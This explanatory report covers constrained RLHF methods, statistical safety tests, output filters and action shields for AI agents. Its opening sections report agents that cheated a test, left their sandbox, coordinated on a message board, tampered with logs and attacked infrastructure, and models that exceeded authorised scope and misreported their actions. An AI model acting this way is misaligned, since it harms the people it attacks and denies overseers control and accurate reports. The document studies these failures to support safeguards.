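These rewards came from checking whether an agent had completed a task, not from people comparing answers. GPT-4o learned from a mixture of signals, and the program-writing model in Wen and colleagues' experiment learned from tests. The cases therefore show that limits a model learns through reward are weak, whether or not the reward comes from human comparisons.

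Difficult tasks made the problem worse. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

Impossible tasks are dangerous when only success earns a reward. Suppose an agent can't solve a task honestly but has a 5% chance of obtaining the answer by leaving its test environment. If success earns 1, leaving earns 0.05 on average and stopping earns 0, so training favours leaving. OpenAI is now adding graders that reward agents for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. If stopping earned 0.1 in this example, training would favour stopping, but it would favour leaving again if the chance of success rose to 20%, as it might with a more capable model.

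Much of the misconduct during the incident could not have earned a higher score. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answers by cheating, but they suggested in their messages and reasoning that the scorer might also check how they had found them. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so days of further break-ins did not raise their scores. Greenblatt reports that agents found a cheat for the whole test within four hours, then worked for days on getting the scorer to accept it and tried to tamper with logs. A tendency that earlier training has strengthened can persist in a test that does not reward it.

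In the records, some agents also recognised the limit. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning but continued with it. Another paused, then continued when a different agent posted "GO". Others refused to take part, and one wrote "clearly unethical. We won't." A trained limit of this kind makes a violation less likely but does not rule it out, just as a model that refuses a harmful request once may comply when sampled again.

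When many agents run, even a small chance that each one crosses a limit matters. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 1% chance of crossing a limit, the chance that none would cross it is about six in a million. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software. The July tests used neither. In the example, a hundredfold reduction to 0.01% per agent would still leave an 11% chance that at least one agent crosses the limit. The real agents were not independent, because the message board let one agent's discovery help the rest.

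No one has proved that the rewarded cheating in training caused the incident. OpenAI says only that it may have contributed, and its evidence is that the behaviour increased in training before it appeared in the tests. The Decoder reports that METR, which evaluates AI systems and investigated the incident with Redwood Research, has called for experiments that remove parts of the training data and measure how behaviour changes. Such experiments could separate the effect of rewarded cheating from that of training agents to work together, which OpenAI believes led to the unauthorised communication.

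### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

The following September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Internal tests had found that the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, and did not always report its actions accurately. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and telling users about its work. Neither that article nor Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* gives a failure rate, so it is unclear how far the model fell short.

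Mint's report suggests why the limit was hard to teach. OpenAI had reduced what Jain called "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult, and had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised action. An agent that never stops to ask permission may finish more tasks, but it will sometimes exceed its permission. If a single reward combines persistence and restraint, a gain in persistence can offset some loss of restraint.

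By contrast, when OpenAI decided whether to release the model, it did not let improvements in some respects make up for the model's failure to stay within scope. In effect, OpenAI imposed a constraint, but on the finished model rather than through the reward.

In a separate case that month, an agent in training reached a public chatbot on 20 September, although it was supposed to work offline. Mint reports that a monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. The model involved was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

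### Fewer harmful answers on average

RLHF usually reduces harmful output, as it did for InstructGPT and for OpenAI's model trained on human safety comparisons. More recently, in a 2026 experiment by Chittepu and colleagues, Safe RLHF raised the share of safe answers from 55% to 93%. The method's own cost model judged the answers, but such a large improvement is hard to attribute to the choice of judge alone.

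Learned rewards favour agreeing with a mistake on 30% to 40% of questions, but they favour correcting it on most of the others. Shapira and colleagues found that selecting answers by reward made sycophancy rarer on the questions where the reward favoured correction. A developer who abandoned the learned reward would lose this benefit too.

OpenAI reports that its newest models have made progress on the limits that failed in July. Its safety overview describes GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the shelved model, as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope, though not through reinforcement learning alone.

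The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found contrary evidence when it tested the models in simulated cybersecurity exercises without OpenAI's standard safeguards. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software they depend on, in 29.2% of runs. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which the institute tested on a smaller set. In some runs, Astra attacked simulated targets after being explicitly told that anything not listed was out of bounds. The institute cautioned that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation.

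Both results may be right. OpenAI used a broad set of tests, while the institute looked at one kind of exercise in which an attack was available. The institute's figures also count completed attacks, so they combine a model's tendency to attack with its ability to succeed. If two models each attempted an attack in 30% of runs, and one succeeded in a fifth of its attempts and the other in nearly all of them, their figures would be 6% and almost 30%. Ability can't be the whole explanation, because Astra sometimes noted in its reasoning that an action was out of scope and then took it. But a new model that exceeds its scope no more often than the old one will still do more damage if it is better at what it attempts.

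## Training under an explicit cost limit

OpenAI applied its limit to GPT-6.1 Astra by withholding the finished model, but developers can also apply a limit during training. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced what they believe was the first method to do this for language models trained on human comparisons. The method measures harm separately from helpfulness, limits the average harm, and raises the penalty for harm while the policy exceeds the limit.

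### Separate judgements of helpfulness and harm

Crowdworkers first label each answer safe or unsafe. An answer is safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm. The workers then compare answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan may win on helpfulness while a refusal wins on harmlessness. Workers agreed with one another on 69% of helpfulness comparisons and 67% of harmlessness comparisons, but on only 62% when asked for a single overall preference.

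The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness comparisons and safety labels train a cost model, and the labels set its zero point.

To see how much the safety labels matter, Dai and colleagues trained another cost model on the comparisons alone. On test data it predicted 69.5% of the comparisons but only 55.4% of the labels. The costs of safe and unsafe answers overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them. The model trained on both comparisons and labels predicted 74.5% of the comparisons and 95.6% of the labels.

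### How the multiplier moves

Dai and colleagues ideally want every answer the policy could give to have a cost of zero or less. They consider this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limit the average cost instead. The limit was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two.

The training program maximises reward − λ × cost, where λ is the multiplier. It alternates between updating the policy and updating the multiplier, using the rule

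new λ = λ × exp( α × λ × (average cost − limit) ).

The constant α sets how fast the multiplier changes, and the average cost comes from recent answers. The table shows three updates that use invented average costs and the third round's settings: a limit of −3, a starting multiplier of 1, and α = 0.04.

| Update | λ before | Average cost | Excess over the limit | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1 | 4 | 1.174 |
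| 2 | 1.174 | −1 | 2 | 1.289 |
| 3 | 1.289 | −5 | −2 | 1.163 |

The first two averages are above −3, so the multiplier rises. The third is below −3, so the multiplier falls and helpfulness gets more weight relative to cost. The program divides the combined score by 1 + λ, so the cost has 50% of the total weight at the start, 56% after the second update and 54% after the third.

Because λ also appears in the exponent, a small multiplier changes slowly. An excess of 4 raises a multiplier of 1 by 17% in one update, but a multiplier of 0.01 by only 0.16%. At that excess, returning from 0.01 to 1 would take about 620 updates, roughly twice the number of steps in the first round's training curve. A policy that has stayed well within the limit for a long time could then exceed it for hundreds of updates before the penalty grew large enough to correct it.

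### Three rounds and seven fixed weights

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that often complied with harmful requests. Before the second and third rounds of training, researchers attacked the latest version of the model and added the successful prompts to the data. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. In human comparisons, the final model gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. These gains imply that people would prefer its answers to Alpaca-7B's about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

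About one answer in 41 was still harmful. The improvement resulted from the whole procedure, including new prompts and labels in each round, so it does not show the effect of the limit alone.

In a more direct test, Dai and colleagues replaced the multiplier with a fixed weight ν, so that the policy trained on reward − ν × cost. They call this "reward shaping", but unlike potential-based shaping, it changes which policies are optimal. They tried weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The two lowest and the three highest each improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the objectives better, but improved them less than Safe RLHF did.

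This result favours an adjustable multiplier in practice, but it doesn't rule out fixed weights. With a KL penalty, some fixed weight gives the same optimal policy as the cost limit, and that weight may have been between two of those tested. Adjusting the multiplier during training is a way to search for that weight in a single run, whereas a developer who fixes the weight has to guess it.

The test may also have put the fixed weights at a disadvantage. The fixed-weight formula does not divide the score by 1 + ν. If the training program didn't either, a weight of 2 made the combined score three times as large relative to the KL penalty as it would be in Safe RLHF. The policy could then move further from the base model and exploit more of the learned models' errors.

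The comparison dates from 2024 and used one small model. Researchers have since changed what the limit measures and how they check it, and one group has returned to a fixed weight in a different form.

### What a met limit leaves open

Because the limit applies to an average, safe answers can still offset harmful ones. The costs are also estimates, from a model that misclassified about 15% of test answers in the second and third rounds. To guard against overoptimisation, Dai and colleagues evaluated the policy at several points in each run, partly with human judges, and chose a point where it had trained enough but not too much.

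The average cost covers only the prompts used in training. After the first round, the model refused to judge government officials by race when asked directly, but researchers attacking it could still get it to write a Python program that did so. The first round's average cost had not revealed this weakness.

Training also meets the limit only approximately. The multiplier is updated from a moving average of the cost while the policy keeps changing, and a run can end with the average cost above the limit. Safe RLHF has no final test for this.

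### A pessimistic limit and a held-out test

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier et al., 2025) introduces HC-RLHF, a method that trains the policy on one set of prompts and tests its safety on another. If the policy fails, the method returns "No Solution Found", and the developer may go back to the base model.

The test calculates an upper bound on the average cost:

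upper bound = sample average + t × s / √m.

Here m is the number of test prompts and s is the standard deviation of the costs. The factor t comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.28 for 90% confidence when there are many prompts. Suppose the limit is 0, the sample average is −0.2 and s is 5. The policy passes with 4,000 prompts, because the bound is −0.2 + 0.10 = −0.10, but fails with 100, because the bound rises to −0.2 + 0.65 = 0.45.

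A policy trained to only just meet the cost limit would usually fail the final test. HC-RLHF therefore applies the limit during training to the average cost plus a safety margin. This margin has to be larger than the test's margin because training evaluates many candidate policies on the same prompts, which leads to overconfidence. Chittepu and colleagues use four times the statistical margin for a training batch plus twice the margin for the final test.

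The method provably returns a policy over the limit with a probability of at most δ, which is set to 10% in the main check. This 10% caps the chance that a run of the procedure returns a policy over the limit, not the share of returned policies that are over it. If training produced only policies just over the limit, about one in ten would pass the test, and all of those would break the limit. In that case, a developer who retrained and retested ten times, with new test prompts each time, would have about a 65% chance of at least one policy passing.

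The proof assumes the sample average follows a bell curve. This is a good approximation for large tests, unless some very rare costs are extreme. If one answer in a million had a cost of a million, such answers would raise the true average by 1, but 99.6% of tests with 4,000 prompts would not include one. Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound without this assumption if costs have a known minimum and maximum. For costs between −20 and 20, it would widen the margin in the example from 0.10 to 0.68, and the policy tested on 4,000 prompts would fail.

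The guarantee also requires users' prompts to come from the same source as the test prompts, and it applies only to the learned cost. Relying on the learned cost is a particular weakness in HC-RLHF because its cost model learns from comparisons alone, which makes the model's zero point arbitrary. Passing a limit of 0 with 90% confidence therefore does not establish that the answers are safe on average.

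In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, every policy passed the test, and none exceeded the limit on a large separate data set. If the trials were independent, 30 successes would support a failure rate below 9.5% at 95% confidence, just within the promised 10%. The evidence is somewhat weaker because the trials resampled their training data from the same pool.

Chittepu and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model under each of five cost limits, from 0 down to −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. Each result comes from one run, but the two misses show that adjusting a multiplier does not ensure that the final policy meets the limit.

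With GPT-4 as the judge, HC-RLHF's answers to 100 new prompts were less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46 cases, more harmful in 29, and tied in 25. If neither method were better, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time.

### A condition on the whole cost distribution

RAD, a 2026 method by Chittepu and colleagues, compares the policy's costs with the base model's, rank by rank. Statisticians call it first-order stochastic dominance when the policy's cost is no higher at any rank. In that case, the policy's average cost, its probability of exceeding any given cost, and the average cost of its worst answers are also no higher than the base model's.

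However, the condition used in training is weaker. It requires the improvements at the ranks where the policy does better to add up to at least a set amount, which was 10 in the experiments. Ranks where the policy does worse count as zero.

In an extreme case, all of the base model's answers cost 0, while 99% of the policy's answers cost −13 and the other 1% cost 1,000. The improvements total 0.99 × 13 = 12.87, so the policy meets the condition. It also meets a version restricted to the worst 5% of answers, because four fifths of those improve by 13, for a total of 0.8 × 13 = 10.4. Yet the average cost of the worst 5% rises from 0 to 189.6.

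The theorem for RAD guarantees the required improvement minus the total deterioration at other ranks, so it guarantees the full improvement only if no rank gets worse. Chittepu and colleagues say that the deterioration typically approaches zero near the end of training. In their experiments, each of the seven versions of RAD improved on the base model by its own measure, so the improvements outweighed any deterioration.

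The comparison with Safe RLHF was less consistent. Safe RLHF gave safe answers 93% of the time. Five versions did better, but two did worse, at 92% and 88%. The 88% version, which concentrates on a single rank, also varied widely between training runs.

Comparing the policy's costs with the base model's partly avoids the problem of the undetermined zero, since adding the same constant to every cost leaves the gaps unchanged. But preference comparisons also leave a separate constant undetermined for each prompt, and those constants can change how answers to different prompts rank. The guarantee is only relative to the base model, so a policy that greatly improves on a dangerous base model may still be dangerous. RAD has no held-out test and gives no confidence level.

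### A fixed penalty and a claim of certification

Pandit and colleagues call their 2025 method Certifiable Safe-RLHF. Their cost model learns only from labels that mark answers safe or unsafe, so its output is an estimated probability of being unsafe. They also replace the moving multiplier with a fixed weight on the part of the average cost that exceeds the limit d:

maximise: average reward − λ × max(average cost − d, 0).

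Without a KL penalty, this method can hold a policy at a cost limit where an ordinary penalty with a fixed weight cannot. In the earlier example, the risky action has a reward and a cost of 1, the safe action has a reward and a cost of 0, and the average cost may be at most 0.3. Under the new penalty, taking the risky action more often raises the total until the policy takes it 30% of the time. Beyond that, the reward grows at a rate of 1 and the penalty at a rate of λ, so any λ above 1 makes 30% the best share. If the reward for the risky action changes, the same λ still works as long as it exceeds the new reward.

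The claim of certification rests on a theorem that the optimal policy exceeds the limit by at most ε if every reward lies between −R and R and λ is at least R/ε. The reasoning is that a large enough penalty outweighs any reward the policy could gain by exceeding the limit. But the reward can rise from −R to R, a gain of 2R, so λ must be at least 2R/ε, twice the stated minimum.

A small example confirms this. With R = 1 and ε = 0.01, the theorem requires a λ of 100. Suppose the cost limit is 0 and the policy chooses between a first answer with reward 1 and cost 0.019 and a second with reward −1 and cost 0. Always giving the first answer yields a penalized reward of 1 − 100 × 0.019 = −0.9, which is higher than the second answer's −1. The optimal policy therefore exceeds the limit by 0.019, almost twice what the theorem allows. Doubling the required λ corrects the error.

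Even the corrected theorem gives no guarantee for the models that Pandit and colleagues trained. It applies to the exact optimum of an objective without a KL penalty, but they added a KL penalty, and training only approximates the optimum. They also chose a "moderate" λ by experiment, without checking it against R. The theorem limits only the average score of a classifier, which makes mistakes. Of 1,000 answers from their model, the classifier passed 898, and human experts judged 56 of those (about 6%) unsafe.

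The method still did well in tests. Human judges compared its answers with Safe RLHF's on 1,172 prompts and found them less harmful in 677 cases, more harmful in 455, and equally harmful in 40. On 120 new jailbreak prompts, the classifier rated 106 of its answers safe, compared with 22 of Safe RLHF's, but training had optimised the policy against that same classifier. Because Pandit and colleagues changed both the cost model and the penalty, these comparisons do not show that a fixed penalty works better than a multiplier.

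They found that Safe RLHF's cost model rated only 94 of 1,000 Safe RLHF answers safe, although human experts rated at least 714 of them safe. This is hard to reconcile with the accuracy of 85% to 96% that Dai and colleagues measured, or with training that aimed for a negative average cost. The prompts may have been very different, or the two groups may have applied different thresholds.

### A guarantee about the true reward

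In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, Latham and Moharrami (2026) prove a guarantee that covers the true reward behind people's choices, not only the learned scores. The method is offline, meaning that it uses a fixed set of comparisons. Two groups of people, or one group using two criteria, judge the same pairs of answers. The policy maximises the reward behind the first set of judgments while keeping the average reward behind the second above a minimum. This is equivalent to setting a maximum on a cost, because a cost is a reward with the sign reversed.

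For any fixed multiplier, the formula for the optimal policy gives the probability of every answer, so the program only has to find the multiplier. Raising the multiplier never increases the average cost, so the program can start with an interval that contains the right value and repeatedly halve it. To allow for errors in the learned cost, the program first tightens the limit by a proven bound on those errors.

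In the two-action example, let β be 0.1, let the base model take each action half the time, and let the error bound be 0.05. The tightened limit is then 0.25. The method starts with multipliers between 0 and 4 and tries these values in turn:

| Multiplier | Share of risky actions | Meets the tightened limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005% | Yes |
| 1 | 50% | No |
| 1.5 | 0.7% | Yes |
| 1.25 | 8% | Yes |
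| 1.125 | 22% | Yes |
| 1.0625 | 35% | No |

If the search stops here, it returns the policy for 1.125, the lowest multiplier found whose policy meets the tightened limit. That policy's true average cost is at most about 0.22 + 0.05 = 0.27, which is below 0.3. If the program finds no policy that meets the tightened limit, it stops without returning one. Latham and Moharrami prove that, at a confidence level chosen in advance, every policy the method returns meets the true limit.

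They also prove that an ordinary step-by-step adjustment of the multiplier converges. In the same example, without the tightening, the excess due to an unfinished search is at most about 8.3/(T + 1) after T updates, so about 830 updates are enough to reduce it to 0.01. The proof does not cover Safe RLHF, which uses a different update rule.

These results require strong assumptions. People's choices must follow the Bradley-Terry model, and both rewards must be weighted sums of known features. There must be finitely many prompts and possible answers, and the program must calculate averages over them exactly. The developer must also supply a meaningful zero for the second reward, because comparisons can't determine one. Latham and Moharrami state that the guarantee covers an average over a fixed distribution of prompts, not individual prompts, individual answers or a change in the distribution.

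The error bound can also require an impossible amount of data. With 768 features, as in the experiment, and rewards between −2 and 2, an error bound of 0.1 requires about 190 billion comparisons, assuming the features vary as evenly as possible and the unspecified constant in the bound is 1. The experiment had about 74,000 comparisons, and its fitted weights allowed rewards of up to 116 in magnitude. For that range, the required number of comparisons has more than 200 digits. Sharper bounds could lower these figures, but the general bound gives no useful guarantee for this experiment.

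In the experiment, the policy only had to divide probability between two stored answers to each prompt, maximising a safety score while keeping a helpfulness score above a minimum. The helpfulness score fell 0.0006 below the minimum on the training data but met it on the test data. Both scores came from learned models, and the program used an update rule that the theorems do not cover.

### The price of certainty

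A developer can avoid most of these assumptions by testing the finished policy, whichever method produced it. If the policy breaks a rule with probability p on each prompt, the chance of seeing no violation in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the violation rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

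| Tests without a violation | Upper bound, 95% confidence | Upper bound, 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 6.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.69% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.069% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 2.3 in a million |

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes only 2.3 times as many tests, whereas making the bound a thousand times lower takes a thousand times as many. If a person needs 30 seconds to judge each answer, judging three million answers takes 25,000 hours. A single violation among them would raise the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

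An automatic judge costs less but makes errors. If it misses 8% of violations, the bound rises to about 3.3/n. If it wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, three million tests produce about 300 false alarms for people to check. Like any bound on an average rate, this one does not apply when an attacker chooses the prompts.

The table compares this kind of testing with what each training method can guarantee.

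| Method | Quantity bounded | Over which prompts | Confidence | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Average learned cost, approximately | Training prompts | None stated | Training settles within the limit |
| HC-RLHF | Average learned cost | Prompts from the same source as the test | Chosen in advance; 90% in the main check | Independent test prompts; sample average follows a bell curve |
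| RAD | Improvement on the base model in a chosen measure of learned cost | Training prompts | None stated | Training meets the condition; no rank gets worse |
| Certifiable Safe-RLHF | Average classifier score, to within ε | Training prompts | None stated | Exact optimum; no KL penalty; λ of at least 2R/ε |
| Offline constrained RLHF | Average true value of the second reward | A known, fixed distribution | Chosen in advance | Bradley-Terry choices; linear rewards; enough varied data; a calibrated zero; exact calculation |
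| Testing with no violations | Rate of violations, at most about 3/n | Prompts from the same source as the test | 95% | Independent tests; a judge that catches every violation |

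## Limits enforced when the system runs

Software outside the model can block violations by checking each answer before a user sees it or each action before it takes effect. The model may still produce forbidden outputs, so any guarantee depends on the check. Testing a finished policy can put an upper bound on how often it is likely to break a rule, but it doesn't block individual violations.

Some checks compare a score with a cut-off, and their provable guarantees hold only on average. Checks that apply an exact rule to a structured action, such as a payment, can have guarantees that cover every action.

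### Calibrating a cut-off

*MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) chooses cut-offs for several scores at once. The developer ranks the scores by priority, and the first one above its cut-off determines what happens. For example, the system might withhold an answer with a high unsafety score and add a warning to one with a high uncertainty score. If no score is above its cut-off, the user gets the original answer. Each intervention carries a penalty, because users dislike warnings and dislike refusals more. The developer sets a limit on the average penalty for each intervention, and the method sets each cut-off about as low as its limit allows.

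The budgets therefore limit the cost of intervening, not the harm that gets through. If withholding an answer has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.05, the system withholds at most 5% of answers on average. If 20% of the model's answers are unsafe, at least three quarters of the unsafe answers get past this filter.

To set the cut-offs, the developer scores a calibration set of answers held back for this purpose. Joshi and colleagues show that a simple procedure, which they call MultiRisk-Base, does not guarantee that new answers will stay within the budget, even if the calibration answers do. Suppose the calibration set contains 20 answers, all with different scores, and the budget is 5%. The procedure sets the cut-off at the second-highest score, which leaves exactly one answer in 20 above it. A new answer from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the combined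 ranking, so it has 2 chances in 21 of landing above the cut-off, or 9.5%, almost twice the budget.

The full method counts the new answer in advance, at the highest cost it could have. With n calibration answers, it looks for the lowest cut-off at which

(total cost on the calibration answers + highest possible cost) / (n + 1) ≤ budget.

In the example, if one answer in the set scored above the cut-off, the probability of a new answer exceeding it would be 2/21, which is too high. The cut-off therefore has to be the highest score in the set, which lowers the probability to 1/21, or 4.8%. Later filters need more care because they receive only the answers that earlier filters let through. The method sets each later cut-off as if the earlier ones were slightly higher than they are, which would let more answers through.

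Joshi and colleagues prove that every average cost stays within its budget if the costs have known bounds, the budgets are achievable, and the calibration data and new data are exchangeable. Data are exchangeable when every order of the data points is equally likely, as when they come independently from one source. The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the score distribution.

The theorem's guarantee is an average over calibration sets as well as new answers. About 36% of calibration sets of 20 answers would produce a cut-off that withholds more than 5% of future answers. With 1,000 calibration answers, almost half would, though usually by less than a percentage point. Learn then Test, an earlier method, guarantees with a stated probability that the chosen cut-offs meet all the limits, but its correction for testing many settings makes it more cautious. Joshi and colleagues compared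 MultiRisk with Learn then Test on PKU-SafeRLHF, using two scores for harmfulness and one for uncertainty. MultiRisk kept all three measures close to their targets and did better on helpfulness, but part of that advantage may come from its weaker guarantee.

A developer can use the same arithmetic to limit harm with a single filter. Conformal risk control, the one-filter method that MultiRisk extends, works for any loss that moves in only one direction as the cut-off moves. The developer assigns a loss of 1 to each harmful answer that passes, then lowers the cut-off until the formula gives 1% or less. With 999 labelled calibration answers, at most nine harmful ones may pass. The guarantee holds even if the score predicts harm poorly, but in that case the filter must withhold many harmless answers too.

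New prompts must still resemble the calibration prompts. If the share of risky prompts triples after calibration, about three times as many harmful answers may get through. Updating the model can also break exchangeability, because its answers no longer come from the same source as the calibration answers. An attacker breaks exchangeability on purpose by rewording a request until its score falls below the cut-off.

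### A cost weight during decoding

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, apply a cost limit while the system is choosing an answer, whereas a filter acts after the choice. Their method, LARA, does not change the model's parameters and ranks candidate answers by reward − λ × cost. To find λ, it draws answers from the unchanged model for a small set of prompts and calculates the weight that would bring the optimal policy's average cost down to the limit.

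With best-of-n sampling, the system then returns the candidate with the highest combined score. At λ = 0.6, the value found for one model, an answer with a reward of 3 and a cost of 4 scores 0.6. A safer answer with a reward of 1 and a cost of −1 scores 1.6, so the system returns that one instead. As in Safe RLHF, a high enough reward can still outweigh the cost, and the limit applies only to the average learned cost.

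The mathematics is exact for the optimal policy over whole answers, which best-of-n only approximates. If the system draws only one answer, λ has no effect on what the user gets. A decoder can instead apply the weight token by token, but Chittepu and colleagues call this a heuristic because the correct probability of each token depends on every way the answer could continue. They also warn that the weight may be wrong for prompts unlike those in the calibration set.

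On 1,024 test prompts, LARA with best-of-n balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than the other methods that leave the model unchanged, although Safe RLHF did better. Learned reward and cost models judged these results. When GPT-4o-mini judged the best-of-n answers, changing the weight λ made little difference. Chittepu and colleagues think GPT-4o-mini merged the two qualities, because its ratings for them had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models. They may be right, but the benefit of the weight still has little support from an independent judge.

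### A rule that blocks an action

In formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems, a shield is a component that checks each action a policy proposes and blocks any action that breaks a formal rule. Suppose a shop lets an AI agent deal with complaints, and refunds above $100 need a manager's approval. The agent pays a refund by calling a payment tool with an order number and an amount. A shield in front of the tool applies this rule:

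block the call if the amount is above 100 and there is no approval on record for the order.

A customer demands $250 immediately, and the agent proposes the payment. The shield checks the amount, finds no approval, and blocks the payment with a message that a manager must approve it first. The agent can ask the manager and then repeat the call.

Now suppose the shop relies on a reward that scores paying without approval 5 points below asking for approval. With β at 1 and a base model that chooses either action equally often, the optimal policy still pays without approval about once in 150 such cases. An agent behind a shield may propose the payment just as often, but the shield blocks it every time.

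The proof takes three steps. Money leaves only if the payment tool runs, the tool runs only if the shield passes the call, and the shield passes no call that breaks the rule. The proof holds for every prompt, including an attacker's, and doesn't depend on a sample size or confidence level. It assumes that the tool is the only way to pay, that the shield reads the amount and the record correctly, and that the agent can't write approvals itself. The assumption that there is no other route can easily fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents left their test environment in July 2026.

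The rule may also not match what the shop wants. An agent could send three refunds of $90 for the same order, and the rule would permit each one. To prevent this, the rule has to limit the total refunded on an order, and the shield needs a record of earlier refunds.

### Shields built from a manual

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) turns ordinary written manuals into shields that keep track of earlier steps. Its main example is a manual for booking business trips. The agent must check the distance before booking anything and may not book a flight of less than 500 km. It may book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is available.

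A group of language models translates the manual into two kinds of formal statement. The models write rules about the order of events, such as "no booking for this route until a distance check for this route", in linear temporal logic. They write conditions on the details of a call, such as the class of a seat, for a solver that can check whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all be met and find values that meet them.

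Software then treats the temporal rules as a game in which the agent chooses calls and the environment determines their results. A call is unsafe if it breaks a rule immediately or leads to a position from which the agent can't avoid breaking one. Ending the session before the trip is booked is unsafe because the rules require the booking. The shield blocks unsafe calls and suggests a call that would make progress. If an agent tries to book a train too early, the shield returns the rule the call would have broken and suggests checking the distance.

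If the developer controls how the agent's model generates text, the shield can also act on individual tokens. It sets a token's probability to exactly zero if the token can lead only to the name of an unsafe tool, which training alone can't do. But it restricts each detail of a call separately, so the agent can still combine permitted details into a forbidden call. The finished call therefore also goes through the full check.

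Anand and colleagues ran each test task five times and counted it as a success only if all five runs succeeded. The table gives the results for two commercial models in four areas of their benchmark, MANTRA.

| Area | GPT-5.4 mini, without and with shield | Haiku 4.5, without and with shield |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62%, 77% | 64%, 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49%, 63% | 58%, 72% |
| Retail | 21%, 40% | 23%, 26% |
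| Airline | 34%, 61% | 55%, 64% |

All eight scores rose, but each has a standard error of five to eight percentage points, so Haiku's small gain in retail could be due to chance. The gains were larger for weak models on AgentOrca, another group's benchmark. Llama 3.1 went from 0% to 76% on banking tasks and from 0% to 85% on healthcare tasks. On MANTRA, other guards helped less, often because agents kept repeating the blocked call without learning what to do instead.

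Even with the shield, both models failed most of the retail tasks. An agent can fail without violating a rule, for example by never finishing the task. But the shield's guarantee covers only the formal rules, and the benchmark tests whether the agent did what the manual requires.

### Policies written as code

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) translate written policies into Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services for rules about who may do what. They work with an 88-rule policy for agents that read and change medical records. Other researchers had drafted the policy with GPT-5.2 and programmed 23 of its rules by hand.

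In the new method, a language model writes the Cedar rules. A program rejects rules that have faulty syntax, contradict each other or have no effect. Another language model then judges whether the rules match the policy's meaning. To make the comparison fair, Mondl and colleagues also copied some checks from the earlier hand-written software, so not every Cedar rule came from the policy text.

Recorded agent runs were replayed to see which ones the translated Cedar rules would have blocked. The agents had broken none of the 23 hand-written rules active during those runs, but the Cedar rules would have blocked 167 of 300 ordinary runs (55.7%) and 42 of 49 runs with prompts designed to cause violations (85.7%). The translated rules cover more of the policy than the hand-written ones.

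It is less clear whether an agent could work under these rules. Of the 86 ordinary runs in which the agent tried to change a record, Cedar blocked 85, one fewer than a ban on all changes would have blocked. The two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate which patient it means and to obtain confirmation before a change. A live agent might do both after being blocked, but these runs were recorded, so the agent couldn't respond. Mondl and colleagues set out to measure coverage, not usefulness, and they warn that developers may switch off protection that gets in the way. All three work at Sondera, whose open-source software enforces the rules.

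Cedar does not store earlier steps, so by itself it could not stop the three $90 refunds. The surrounding software would have to supply the running total.

### Wrong rules, wrong facts and free text

A shield enforces a mistranslated rule as strictly as a correct one. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and identified translation into formal language as the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations had valid syntax but only 24.8% had the right meaning, so a syntax check would have missed most of the errors. The best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. The benchmark used descriptions of planning problems, not company policies, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may do much better on such policies.

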